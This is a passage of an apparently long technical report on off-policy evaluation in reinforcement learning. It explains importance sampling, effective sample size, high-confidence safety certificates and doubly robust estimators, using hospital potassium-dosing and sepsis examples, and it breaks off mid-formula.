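# Behaviour policy and evaluation policy in off-policy evaluation, and what their mismatch does to safety certificates

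## The two policies and what a safety certificate claims

Off-policy evaluation uses statistical methods to estimate how well one decision rule would perform, using only records of decisions made under a different rule. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions and their rewards, and matters most where trying out a bad rule would hurt someone. A statistician uses the old records to calculate a figure that the new rule's true performance very probably exceeds, and the people in charge accept or refuse the rule based on that figure. The old records provide less evidence about the new rule the more it differs from the old one.

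### A dosing rule and the records that have to judge it

Hospital patients with low potassium may receive it intravenously, and someone has to decide every few hours how much to give. In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) used this decision as a test case, with data from MIMIC-IV, a database of health records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They split the patients into a group that received lower doses (under 20 mEq/L) and a group that received higher ones, then used the low-dose records to estimate how well the high-dose practice would do.

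The case is enough to introduce the field's vocabulary. A *state* is the description of the situation at the moment of decision, here twenty numbers that cover laboratory results, medicines already given and fixed facts such as age, each set describing a four-hour stretch of the stay. An *action* is one of the available choices, here five doses of potassium. A *reward* is the score that follows an action: 1 if the patient's potassium is between 3.5 and 4.5 mmol/L within two hours of the dose, and 0 if not. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). (A rule that always prescribes the same dose in the same state is the special case where one of the probabilities is 1.)

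One patient's recorded states, actions and rewards, in order, form a *trajectory*, and the number of decisions in it is the *horizon*, T. The longest horizon in the potassium data is 189, though most patients have fewer than 20 decisions. The *return* is the total reward of a trajectory. Since totals come in all sizes, it helps to put them on a common scale, and Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, do so with

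R = (total reward − R₋) / (R₊ − R₋),

where R₋ and R₊ are the lowest and highest totals possible, so that R always lies between 0 and 1. (They also allow later rewards to count for less than earlier ones.) For a patient with ten dosing decisions, R₋ is 0 and R₊ is 10, and if potassium was in range after seven of the doses the return is 0.7. The performance of a policy π is its *expected return*, J(π), the average over all the trajectories that the policy could produce.

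The *behaviour policy*, π_b, is the policy that generated the data, which in Boston was the low-dose practice. The *evaluation policy*, π_e, is the policy whose performance someone wants to know, in this case the high-dose practice. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives "logging policy" as a synonym for the behaviour policy and "target policy" for the evaluation policy.

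A behaviour policy can be a computer program, a person, an older system that a new one is meant to replace, or a mixture of these. In the potassium case, it is the pooled habits of many clinicians, none of whom recorded any probabilities. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes the usual approach of treating the patterns in how clinicians select treatments as the behaviour policy and estimating the probabilities with a statistical model fitted to the records. Thomas and colleagues allow for several behaviour policies in one data set, with each trajectory labelled with the policy that produced it.

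Mandyam and colleagues estimated the evaluation policy's value at 0.746 by averaging the returns in the high-dose group. The standard off-policy method, applied to the low-dose records, gave a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.50, which contains 0.746 but is too wide to be of much use to a hospital. The 0.746 figure may also be wrong, because it comes from other patients whose doctors had chosen higher doses for them, not from a trial. If those patients differed in ways that the twenty numbers don't capture, 0.746 is off by an unknown amount.

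### Running the new policy, or not

The alternative is *on-policy* testing, which means running the new policy and averaging the returns. This is statistically hard to beat. If returns are between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the average of 1,000 independent runs within about 0.043 of the true expected return with 95% confidence, whatever the policy is. Off-policy evaluation gives up that precision to avoid running the new policy.

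On-policy testing gives 1,000 patients a rule whose effects are unknown. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* evaluates VentAI, a system that recommends settings for mechanical ventilators, off-policy because a new strategy could expose real patients to a poorly defined risk. Work on treatment policies for intensive care, such as *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), still calls direct interaction with patients infeasible. Medicine is the clearest case, but Thomas and colleagues had digital marketing in mind, where a bad policy costs money, and they also list news recommendation and automatic anaesthesia.

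A simulator can often replace the real environment when the policy controls a robot. Jiang and Xie point out that accurate simulators are hard to build when patients, students or customers are part of the environment, because so much of what matters is psychological or biological. The remaining options are to test the policy in the real environment or to use records of how that environment has responded so far.

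Such records can be plentiful. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, discusses the 2025 OVISS study of when to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock. The study covered more than 14,000 patients and projected lower mortality if the model had guided the timing, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). This is a projection because it estimates what would have happened under a policy that those patients' doctors were not following.

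### Why the average of the logs is the wrong number

Suppose there is one decision and two actions. Action 1 succeeds 70% of the time and action 2 succeeds 50% of the time. The behaviour policy picked each action half the time, so the average success rate in the logs is

0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.60.

The evaluation policy would pick action 1 nine times in ten, so its expected return is

0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.68.

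The logs give a good estimate of the behaviour policy's performance, and ten million more records would only make that estimate of 0.60 more precise. The gap of 0.08 comes from the difference between the policies, so collecting more of the same data would not reduce it.

In this example the mistake is harmless, because the new policy's expected return is higher than the log average. The log average can just as easily be too high. A policy that picks action 1 only one time in ten has an expected return of 0.52, but a hospital that required 0.55 and looked only at the log average of 0.60 would accept it.

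With a single decision, the mismatch is easy to correct by computing each action's success rate and averaging the two rates in the evaluation policy's proportions. Sequences of decisions are much harder. Five possible doses at each of twenty decisions make about 95 trillion different sequences, and any hospital's records contain at most a tiny fraction of them. A dose at noon also changes the potassium level on which the four o'clock decision rests, so after a few steps, patients treated under the two policies are in different conditions. The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each logged outcome by how likely the evaluation policy was to produce it relative to the behaviour policy.

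### The certificate and its two kinds of error

A *certificate* is a statement, at a stated confidence, that a policy's expected return meets a threshold. Issuing one takes three ingredients. Somebody chooses the threshold c, which is often the performance of current practice. Somebody also chooses δ, the failure probability they will tolerate, say 0.05. A statistical procedure then computes from the data a lower confidence bound L, built so that

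Pr( L ≤ J(π_e) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

If L is at least c, the certificate is issued. If L is below c, it is refused.

A *false certificate* is one issued for a policy that does not meet the threshold. This requires L ≥ c while J(π_e) < c, so L must exceed the true value J(π_e). The guarantee depends entirely on L being constructed so that this happens with probability at most δ.

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, applies the same idea to harm. The user defines a measure g that is above zero when behaviour is unacceptable, and the algorithm must return a solution with g ≤ 0 with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper's reinforcement-learning example is a simulated insulin calculator for type 1 diabetes, where g is positive if the new policy would increase the prevalence of low blood sugar.

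δ bounds the probability, over random draws of the data, of certifying a fixed, inadequate policy. With δ = 0.05, if a hospital could collect its records afresh a hundred times and test the same inadequate policy each time, it should expect to issue at most about five false certificates. This does not mean that 95% of issued certificates are true, because a team that tests only inadequate policies will issue few certificates, and all of them will be false.

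The expected return is also an average over patients, so a policy can clear a threshold of 0.75 and still do badly for a minority of them. This is one reason Mandyam and colleagues built a separate method for estimating performance from a given starting state.

The guarantee depends on the procedure used to compute L. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, Mandyam and colleagues tried a shortcut that pools the real logs with artificial trajectories from a learned model of the patient. The evaluation policy's true value was −0.56 (the simulator's rewards run from −1 to 1), but the shortcut gave a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.006. Anyone who required a value of at least −0.1 would have issued a false certificate, and the narrow interval would have made it look very safe.

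The test can also refuse a policy that is good enough, and δ does not limit how often this happens. A procedure that refused every policy would never issue a false certificate, but it would be useless. In the potassium case, if the hospital required 0.60, the high-dose policy would fail because the lower end of its interval is 0.31. Yet the policy's value in the other group of patients was 0.746. It would fail because the low-dose records held too little information about high doses.

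So a refusal does not show that the policy is unsafe. There may be too little relevant data, or the user may have asked for something impossible. UMass' *AI Safety*, a page for general readers, gives the example of several definitions of fairness that no system can satisfy together. For this reason, the University of Massachusetts group's algorithms can return "No Solution Found" instead of a policy. The page also explains that they offer high probability rather than certainty because an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could not act at all.

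Steier (2025) surveys guarantees of this type in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* and recommends that a policy learned from hospital records not be used until someone can certify, with quantified confidence, that it improves on the status quo. Where the records cover the new policy poorly, he recommends abstaining until more data can be collected. That seems right to me as a default for medicine, although it can keep a better policy out of use.

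Throughout this report, "certify" has a statistical meaning. It does not mean that a regulator has approved a policy or that the policy is ready for use on patients. Thomas and colleagues state that their insulin algorithm is not meant for direct use in clinical practice. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) calls for prospective testing after a policy succeeds on past records, because the records cannot show how clinicians adapt to the system, how many alerts it sends them, or what goes wrong when a hospital installs it.

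### The conditions behind the guarantee

The calculation of L depends on four conditions:

- The probability that the behaviour policy gave to each logged action is known.
- The behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the evaluation policy can take in the same state, so that π_b(a | s) > 0 wherever π_e(a | s) > 0; this is the *support condition*, which some authors call coverage.
- The environment stays the same, meaning that a given action in a given state has the same chances of each outcome when the new policy runs as it had when the logs were made.
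- Outcomes are bounded, so that no single trajectory can have a return outside a known range.

The potassium case easily meets the last condition. It does not strictly meet the requirement of known probabilities, because Mandyam and colleagues had to infer both policies from the records by fitting models that imitate the clinicians' choices. The support condition is even more doubtful. They sorted patients by dose, so unless some patients in the low-dose group occasionally received a higher dose, the logs contain no examples of the actions under evaluation. A fitted model can still assign those actions a small positive probability, and the formulas will then return an estimate without any warning.

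## Importance sampling and its cost as the policies diverge

*Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) adapted importance sampling, a classical statistical technique, to reinforcement learning trajectories. Twenty-five years later, Jiang and Xie still begin their account of off-policy evaluation with the same estimator.

### Reweighting a trajectory

Write τ for a trajectory. Its probability under the behaviour policy is a long product. The first state occurs with some probability d(s₁), the policy chooses a₁ with probability π_b(a₁ | s₁), a reward and a next state follow with probability P(r₁, s₂ | s₁, a₁), and so on to the end:

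Pr_b(τ) = d(s₁) × π_b(a₁ | s₁) × P(r₁, s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … × π_b(a_T | s_T) × P(r_T | s_T, a_T).

For the evaluation policy, replace every π_b with π_e and leave d and P alone, because the environment responds to a given action in the same way whoever chose it. In the potassium case d and P describe which patients arrive and how their bodies handle a dose, and nobody can write those probabilities down. Nobody has to, because they cancel when one product is divided by the other:

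w(τ) = Pr_e(τ) / Pr_b(τ) = [π_e(a₁ | s₁) / π_b(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π_e(a_T | s_T) / π_b(a_T | s_T)].

This ratio is the *importance weight* of the trajectory. It depends only on the two policies' probabilities for the logged actions. With n logged trajectories, the importance sampling estimate of the evaluation policy's expected return is

Ĵ = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_nR_n) / n.

(Precup and colleagues wanted the value of a particular action in a particular state, so their product leaves out the ratio for that first action.)

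In the one-decision example from the previous section, with its 50/50 logs, a record of action 1 has weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a record of action 2 has weight 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Suppose 1,000 records divide exactly as expected: 500 uses of action 1 with 350 successes, and 500 uses of action 2 with 250. Then

Ĵ = (350 × 1.8 + 250 × 0.2) / 1,000 = (630 + 50) / 1,000 = 0.68,

which is the evaluation policy's true expected return.

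The estimator is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over all the data sets the behaviour policy could have produced equals the true value. The proof takes one line. For a single trajectory,

E_b[wR] = Σ Pr_b(τ) × [Pr_e(τ) / Pr_b(τ)] × R(τ) = Σ Pr_e(τ) × R(τ) = J(π_e).

The last equals sign needs the support condition. The logs contain only trajectories that the behaviour policy can produce, so the sums cover only those, while J(π_e) sums over every trajectory the evaluation policy can produce. If π_b gives zero probability to something π_e does, the estimate omits its contribution to J(π_e). For example, if the behaviour policy had always picked action 1, every record would have weight 0.9, and the estimate would settle at 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63 however many records were logged. With returns between 0 and 1, this omission can only make the estimate too low, which is cautious when higher returns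 are better but dangerous when the return measures harm.

Setting R = 1 in the same line shows that, under the support condition, the weights average exactly 1.

The derivation uses the state only to look up the two policies' probabilities. Jiang and Xie point out that importance sampling therefore also works when the records show only part of the environment's state. They also note a drawback in that the method treats every sequence of states and actions as a separate branch of an ever-growing tree, and uses no information from one branch to evaluate another.

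### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Because the weights average 1, their sum over n trajectories should be close to n. *Weighted importance sampling*, also called self-normalised importance sampling, divides by the actual sum instead:

Ĵ_w = (w₁R₁ + … + w_nR_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n).

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, so its estimate is a weighted average of the logged returns and cannot fall outside their range. *Ordinary* importance sampling divides by the number of trajectories, so its estimate can. In a data set of 1,000 trajectories, a single one with a weight of 5,000 and a return of 0.7 adds 3.5 to the estimate, even if the true value cannot exceed 1. Precup and colleagues explain that the weighted version is steadier because an unlikely event's large weight appears in the denominator as well as the numerator.

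If every trajectory returns exactly 0.7 regardless of the actions taken, the weighted estimate is 0.7 from the first record onwards. The ordinary estimate is 0.7 times the average weight, so it fluctuates with that average.

In exchange, the weighted estimator is biased. With one record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that record's return, which in the running example averages 0.60, the behaviour policy's performance. With two records the estimate averages 0.64, and with ten about 0.676, approaching the correct value of 0.68. (These averages come from adding up the possible splits between the two actions.) The estimator is therefore *consistent*, converging on the right answer as data accumulate, but in small samples it is biased towards the behaviour policy's performance.

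The direction of this bias matters for a safety certificate because the weighted estimate tends to be too high when the behaviour policy is better than the evaluation policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), a dissertation on high-confidence evaluation, accounts for this in a chart for choosing a method. Before using the approximate bounds, the reader must decide whether they would accept a lower bound on the best behaviour policy's performance, instead of the evaluation policy's, when the evaluation policy is the worse of the two.

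In practice, weighted importance sampling is usually the better choice. Precup and colleagues compared estimators on 100 randomly built problems, each with 100 states and two actions per state. The evaluation policy chose the first action 80% of the time. One behaviour policy chose it 50% of the time, and another 20%. Over up to 1,000 episodes, ordinary importance sampling was slow and had high variance, and the weighted version did much better. In the longer runs, a method that does not use the behaviour policy's probabilities did best. That method and the same paper's per-decision estimator, which weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point, use more structure than ordinary or weighted importance sampling.

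### Effective sample size

How much does the mismatch cost? For a large sample, the variance of the weighted estimate is approximately

(1/n) × E_b[ w² (R − J(π_e))² ].

If the size of the weights has little to do with the returns, this is roughly E_b[w²] times the variance that n runs of the evaluation policy itself would give. So n logged trajectories are worth about

n_eff ≈ n / E_b[w²]

runs of the evaluation policy. This is the *effective sample size*. Analysts compute it from data as (Σw)² / Σw².

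The mean squared weight in the denominator is also a standard distance between distributions. The *chi-squared divergence* is the average of (w − 1)² under the behaviour policy, and since the weights average 1,

E_b[w²] = 1 + χ²(π_e, π_b).

When the policies are identical, every weight is 1, the divergence is 0 and the effective sample size of n trajectories is n. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates the method's accuracy to this divergence. For bounded quantities, a sample much larger than the mean squared weight is enough to guarantee a small error, and the paper also derives necessary sample sizes from the divergence.

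In the one-decision example the mean squared weight is

0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.62 + 0.02 = 1.64,

so 1,000 records should be worth about 610. The exact variances bear this out. With 1,000 records the standard error is 0.015 for running the evaluation policy, 0.019 for weighted importance sampling and 0.026 for the ordinary version. In variance, the weighted estimate is worse than on-policy testing by a factor of 1.59, close to the rule's 1.64. The ordinary estimate is worse by a factor of 3.1, so the rule of thumb flatters it.

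A factor of 1.64 is small for a single decision, but the ratios multiply along the trajectory. If the steps are independent, their mean squares multiply too, so the mean squared weight after T decisions is 1.64 to the power T. The table shows the result for two evaluation policies, one that picks action 1 with probability 0.9 and one that picks it with probability 0.6, both evaluated from 50/50 logs.

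| Decisions per trajectory | Mean squared weight, 0.9 | 100,000 trajectories are worth | Mean squared weight, 0.6 | 100,000 trajectories are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 61,000 | 1.04 | 96,200 |
| 10 | 141 | 710 | 1.48 | 67,600 |
| 20 | 19,800 | 5 | 2.2 | 45,600 |
| 100 | 3 × 10²¹ | far less than 1 | 50 | 1,980 |

At 20 decisions, a hundred thousand logged trajectories provide about as much information about the 0.9 policy as five runs of it would. The largest possible weight, for a trajectory in which the behaviour policy picked action 1 every time, is 1.8 to the 20th power, about 127,500. For the 0.6 policy, the per-step factor of 1.04 also compounds, but slowly enough that a hundred decisions still leave the equivalent of nearly 2,000 useful trajectories.

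These figures assume independent steps with the same probabilities at every decision. Real policies agree in some states and differ in others, and only the disagreements increase the mean squared weight. Suppose the two policies coincided at 15 of the 20 decisions, and at the other five the behaviour policy chose an action with probability 0.5 and the evaluation policy chose it with probability 0.9. The mean squared weight would be about 12, and the 100,000 trajectories would have an effective sample size of about 8,400. The horizon alone is therefore a poor guide, because the
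effective sample size depends on how many decisions in a typical trajectory the new policy would make differently, and how differently.

Published bounds have the same exponential shape. Jiang and Xie take C to be the largest ratio π_e/π_b at any single step and show that the error is at most of the order of

√( C^T × log(1/δ) / n ),

for returns between 0 and 1. They can use C^T, rather than its square, because weights that average 1 have a mean square no greater than their largest value (19,800 against 127,500 in the example). Bossens and Thomas (2022), in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, use a cruder inequality that looks only at the range of the weighted return, and in the same example it would allow a variance of about 4 billion divided by n. Both are worst-case limits. Bossens and Thomas also cite a lower bound, under extra assumptions, that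 grows exponentially too, and they note that the weighted estimator's variance remains exponential in the horizon. Dividing by the sum of the weights softens the problem without removing it.

Jiang and Xie's bound also shows that long horizons are harmless if C is no more than about 1 + 1/T, because C^T then stays below 3 however long the trajectory. Over 20 decisions, this lets the evaluation policy raise an action's probability from 0.50 to only about 0.525. They call the general problem the "curse of horizon", and object that a method restricted to policies this close to current practice excludes many that people want to evaluate.

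### Where the weight sits

The average of 19,800 comes from a very lopsided distribution. Suppose a trajectory consists of 20 independent copies of the one-decision example, and its return is the share of successes. Its weight then depends only on how many times it contains action 1.

| Uses of action 1 out of 20 | Weight | Expected number in 100,000 logged trajectories | Share of the evaluation policy's own trajectories |
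|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00004 | 17,600 | under 0.001% |
| 15 | 2.2 | 1,480 | 3% |
| 17 | 175 | 109 | 19% |
| 18 | 1,574 | 18 | 29% |
| 19 | 14,200 | 2 | 27% |
| 20 | 127,500 | 0.1 | 12% |

About 98% of the logged trajectories have weights below 1, most of them close to zero. Only the few dozen at the bottom of the table resemble what the evaluation policy would do. Thomas's dissertation shows the same pattern in a gridworld, a toy problem in which an agent moves between squares. Of 500,000 importance-weighted returns, 357,160 fall in the first bar of the histogram, which Thomas had to cut off to make the other bars visible.

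The trajectories in the bottom row account for 78% of the mean squared weight but have only a 12% probability under the evaluation policy. A sample without them therefore misses nearly all of the theoretical variance, yet its estimate is off by no more than 0.12. This suggests that the mean squared weight overstates the data needed for a tolerable estimate. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows how to replace this measure.

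Their measure is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of the weight over trajectories from the evaluation policy:

D = E_e[ log w ].

A sample of roughly e^D trajectories is both necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate. Let s be the typical variation in log w across trajectories drawn from the evaluation policy. The average error is small if the sample is larger than e^D by a factor well beyond e^s, and the estimate fails if the sample is smaller than e^D by such a factor. With so small a sample, the ordinary estimate fails even for the constant 1, because it is then the average weight, which very probably falls noticeably below 1.

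One of their own illustrations fits the running example, because the number of uses of action 1 in T independent decisions follows a binomial distribution. For 0.9 against 0.5,

D per step = 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 ≈ 0.368,

so e^D is about 1,570 at 20 decisions, where the variance calculation gave 19,800. At 100 decisions the two figures are about 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10²¹. For the 0.6 policy, they are 7.5 and 50. A hospital gains nothing from learning that it needs ten quadrillion patients rather than three sextillion, but for policies that differ moderately the more lenient figure can separate a feasible evaluation from an impossible one.

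*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that the typical error can be moderate even when the mean squared error is infinite, provided the sample size exceeds the Kullback-Leibler threshold.

The threshold is imprecise at short horizons. In the 20-decision case s is about 2.9, a factor of 19 in either direction, so "about 1,570" means somewhere between 80 and 30,000. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for estimating a probability across a series of problems that may grow steadily harder. It proves that the relative error vanishes if and only if w/n shrinks to zero for outcomes drawn from the target distribution, restricted to the event in question. Applied to trajectories, this condition requires a sample size much larger than the weights that the evaluation policy's runs would have.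 A sample of 100,000 is not comfortably large enough here, because 12% of those runs would have a weight of 127,500.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the same threshold holds for the weighted estimator. They say they did not try to make their error bounds tight enough for practitioners. Their theorems give the order of magnitude of the data needed, but not a bound tight enough for a safety certificate.

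### What no estimator can avoid

All of this concerns importance sampling, and a better method might do better. Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, asked how much better is possible. They considered a single decision among K actions with both policies known, and looked for the smallest mean squared error that any estimator could guarantee across all environments with a given level of noise in the rewards. That error is at least

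¼ × max( largest value over sets B of π_e(B)² × p_B , V₁/n ),

for average rewards between 0 and 1. Here B is any set of actions, π_e(B) is the probability that the evaluation policy picks one of them, and p_B is the probability that none of them appears in the n records.

The term with p_B covers actions that happen to be missing from the log. Suppose the evaluation policy always picks an action that the behaviour policy picks once in a thousand times. With 1,000 records there is a 37% chance that the action never appears, and then two environments that differ only in that action produce identical data. By the bound, the worst-case root-mean-square error is at least 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The support condition holds in this example, because the behaviour policy gives the action positive probability. That is enough for unbiasedness, but it doesn't guarantee that a finite log contains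 the action.

The other term covers noise in the outcomes of actions that do appear:

V₁ = Σ [π_e(a)² / π_b(a)] × σ²(a),

where σ²(a) is the variance of the reward after action a. The factor in brackets is the one that makes up the mean squared weight, so the mismatch enters the floor for every method. As n grows, the constant of ¼ disappears and the floor becomes V₁/n itself.

Importance sampling does not reach this minimum error. Li and colleagues show that the ordinary estimator's mean squared error is exactly (V₁ + V₂)/n, where V₂ comes from chance variation in which actions the log contains, multiplied by the average rewards of those actions. In the running example V₁ is 0.345 and V₂ is 0.336, so about half of the error is avoidable. The unavoidable part, V₁, still exceeds the 0.218 that running the evaluation policy would give. V₂ can be arbitrarily larger than V₁. When rewards are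 nearly constant, V₁ is close to zero and V₂ is not, as in the example where the return was always 0.7.

The regression estimator removes V₂ by averaging the rewards of each action separately, then weighting those averages by the evaluation policy's probabilities. This is the same as importance sampling with the behaviour policy's observed frequencies in place of its true probabilities. The observed frequencies do better because they correct for chance variation in which actions were logged. In simulations with ten actions, 10,000 repetitions and three behaviour policies at growing distances from the evaluation policy, the ordinary estimator's error, multiplied by n, stayed fixed at V₁ + V₂. The regression estimator did badly when n was small, because it scores any unlogged action as zero, but its error multiplied by n quickly approached V₁ as n grew. It is provably optimal in the limit,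 but with finite data it can be worse than the best possible estimator by a factor that grows with the number of actions.

That dependence makes sequences difficult. Li and colleagues extend their results to trajectories by treating each whole trajectory as one action, and show that with K actions and no more than √K records, any estimator has a large error for some evaluation policy. Choosing among five doses at each of twenty decisions gives 95 trillion possible sequences. By this count, an estimator would need data from more than about 9.8 million patients before it could have a small error for every evaluation policy.

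This calculation assumes, however, that the outcome of one sequence of actions reveals nothing about the outcome of another, which is often false. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state, two actions and a behaviour policy that chooses each action with equal probability. To evaluate a policy that always picks action 1 for 20 decisions, importance sampling can use only the trajectories in which the behaviour policy did the same, about one in a million. Yet 100,000 trajectories contain 2 million decisions, around a million for each action, enough to estimate both success rates to within a fraction of a percentage point. The need for exponentially many trajectories in this example therefore comes from importance sampling itself, since the data already contain enough information to evaluate the policy.

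A hospital's problem lies between these extremes. A patient's condition changes over twenty doses, and the doses are not independent trials, but patients who reach similar conditions by different routes do resemble each other. Anyone who pools their data has to defend an assumption about how much pooling is safe. Importance sampling makes no such assumption, which is why its variance is so large.

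### Why a bad mismatch can look calm

An analyst would discard an estimate with a standard error of 3 on a return between 0 and 1, but usually can't tell from the data that the error is that large. In the 20-decision example, most of the variance comes from trajectories with weight 127,500, and 91% of data sets of 100,000 trajectories contain none of them.

The effect is stronger with 1,000 trajectories. In 82% of such data sets, no trajectory contains action 1 more than 17 times, so no weight exceeds 175. The ordinary estimate averages about 0.21 across those data sets, although the evaluation policy's true return is 0.68. The true standard error is 3.1, but the one computed from the sample is typically around 0.1, because the sample contains none of the high-weight trajectories that account for the rest. An interval of two estimated standard errors on either side of the estimate would look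 reasonable but miss the true return by a wide margin.

Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example that amounts to 100 decisions, with action probabilities of 0.5 in the logs and 0.7 under evaluation. They estimated the constant 1, so they knew the actual error at every point. As the sample grew to a million, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout and gave a false picture of convergence. They also prove that the fault is general. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every pair of policies, at which the estimated variance will very probably fall below the tolerance. Since the data that importance sampling really needs can be arbitrarily large, a test that passes everybody at a fixed size cannot be a valid one. (For a tolerance of 0.1 their proof puts that size at up to 2 × 10³⁰³, so the theorem is an argument of principle. The 100-decision example is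 the practical warning.)

In the example with 1,000 trajectories, the ordinary estimate was at least too low rather than too high, so a hospital would have refused a policy it might have accepted. The weighted estimate can be too high. Suppose the two policies are the same as before, but a treatment is harmless (return 1) when a patient receives it at most 17 times in 20 and disastrous (return 0) when the patient receives it more often. The behaviour policy almost never gives it more than 17 times, so its expected return is 0.9998. The evaluation policy does so in 68% of its runs, so its expected return is 0.32. But in 82% of data sets of 1,000 trajectories, every logged return is 1, and the weighted estimate is then exactly 1 with a sample variance of exactly 0. A certificate based on those two numbers would approve the evaluation policy at any threshold up to 1.

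The weights should average 1, but across samples like that one they average about 0.32, because two thirds of what the evaluation policy does is missing from the logs. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes this warning sign from the estimate, so an analyst who uses the weighted version should check the average weight separately. Chatterjee and Diaconis also suggest checking the largest weight as a share of the total, and treating the sample as large enough if the expected value of that share is below a small threshold such as 0.01. In the example, one or two trajectories would usually make up a large part of the total, so the sample would correctly fail this check.

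The largest share and the effective sample size are computed from the observed weights, so they cannot reflect a weight that has not occurred. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct a case with N equally likely outcomes in the logs, where the evaluation distribution places about half its probability on one outcome and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Until that outcome appears, every weight in the sample is ½. The largest share is then 1/n and the effective sample size computed from the data is n, as they would be if the two policies were identical.

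## Estimators that use more structure

Ordinary importance sampling multiplies together one ratio for every decision in a trajectory, whether or not that decision affected a given reward. Other estimators leave out some of the ratios or replace them with quantities learned from the logs. This can greatly reduce the variance, but most of these estimators need an extra assumption, and some are biased when it fails.

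The ratio at step t is ρ_t = π_e(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t), and the product of the ratios up to that step is W_t = ρ₁ × … × ρ_t. The reward at step t is r_t, scaled so that a trajectory's rewards add up to its return. In the 20-decision example, where the behaviour policy picks each action half the time and the evaluation policy picks action 1 nine times in ten, each success adds 0.05. With 1,000 logged trajectories, ordinary importance sampling has a standard error of 3.1 in this example, compared with 0.003 for 1,000 runs of the evaluation policy.

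### Weighting each reward by the decisions before it

Precup and colleagues' per-decision estimator averages the following sum over the logged trajectories:

W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + … + W_T r_T.

A dose at midnight cannot change whether a patient's potassium was in range at noon, so the estimator leaves the midnight ratio out of the noon reward's weight. Given everything that happened up to noon, the product of the later ratios averages 1, so leaving it out does not change the expected value. The estimator is therefore unbiased under the same conditions as ordinary importance sampling, plus the assumption that later actions do not affect earlier rewards.

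In the running example the standard error falls from 3.1 to 0.53, a 36-fold reduction in variance. An error of 0.53 is still useless for a return between 0 and 1, and it stays this large because the last few rewards are weighted by nearly the whole product. If the only reward comes at the end, as when the outcome is survival to discharge, the two estimators are identical.

Bossens and Thomas's state-based importance sampling drops ratios by state instead of by time, leaving out those for decisions made in "negligible" states, where the choice of action hardly matters. One way to find such states is to learn a model and check whether the predicted future reward differs by less than some ε between actions. The variance bound then grows exponentially only in the number of visits to the remaining states. Dropping the ratios introduces a bias equal to their covariance with the rest of the weighted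 return, and the bound on this bias depends partly on the learned model's error. In four test domains, the method consistently lowered the variance and improved accuracy.

### A value model as a baseline

Doubly robust estimation starts from a model's prediction and uses the logs to correct it. The model Q̂(s, a) predicts the reward still to come after action a in state s if the evaluation policy makes all the later decisions. V̂(s) is the average of Q̂(s, a) over the evaluation policy's choices in that state. Jiang and Li (2016) extended the method from single decisions to sequences, and for one trajectory their estimate is

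V̂(s₁) + Σ_t W_t × [ r_t + V̂(s_{t+1}) − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ],

where V̂ is zero after the last decision. The bracket is the model's prediction error at step t. If the model is good, the brackets are small and the large weights have little to multiply. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) describes the model as a *control variate*, a quantity that cancels part of the noise without shifting the average.

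With a single decision, ordinary importance sampling has a variance of 0.68 per record in the running example. Adding a baseline model with the correct success rates (0.70 and 0.50) lowers this to 0.345, which is V₁, the part that Li and colleagues showed to be unavoidable. A crude model that predicts 0.6 for both actions gives 0.355. A model that wrongly predicts certain failure for action 1 and certain success for action 2 raises the variance to 0.81, which is worse than using no model. The expected estimate is 0.68 with all three models if the weights are correct and the model comes from separate data.

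"Doubly" refers to two chances of being right. Suppose the analyst has to estimate the weights as well, and call the estimates ŵ. If q(a) is the true average reward of action a, the bias for a single decision is

Σ_a π_b(a) × [ŵ(a) − w(a)] × [q(a) − Q̂(a)].

The doubly robust estimator's bias depends on the product of the errors in the weights and the model, so it vanishes if either is exactly right. For example, suppose the logs were 50/50 but the analyst believes they were 60/40 and uses the crude model that predicts 0.6. Importance sampling alone would be too low by 0.093 and the model alone by 0.080. The doubly robust estimate is also biased, because both the weights and the model are wrong, but it is too low by only 0.018.

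Jiang and Li also proved a lower bound. Consider an environment in which every history leads to its own state, so that no two routes ever meet. The variance of any unbiased estimator from n trajectories is then at least

(1/n) × { Var[V(s₁)] + Σ_t E_b[ W_t² × Var( r_t + V(s_{t+1}) | history up to a_t ) ] },

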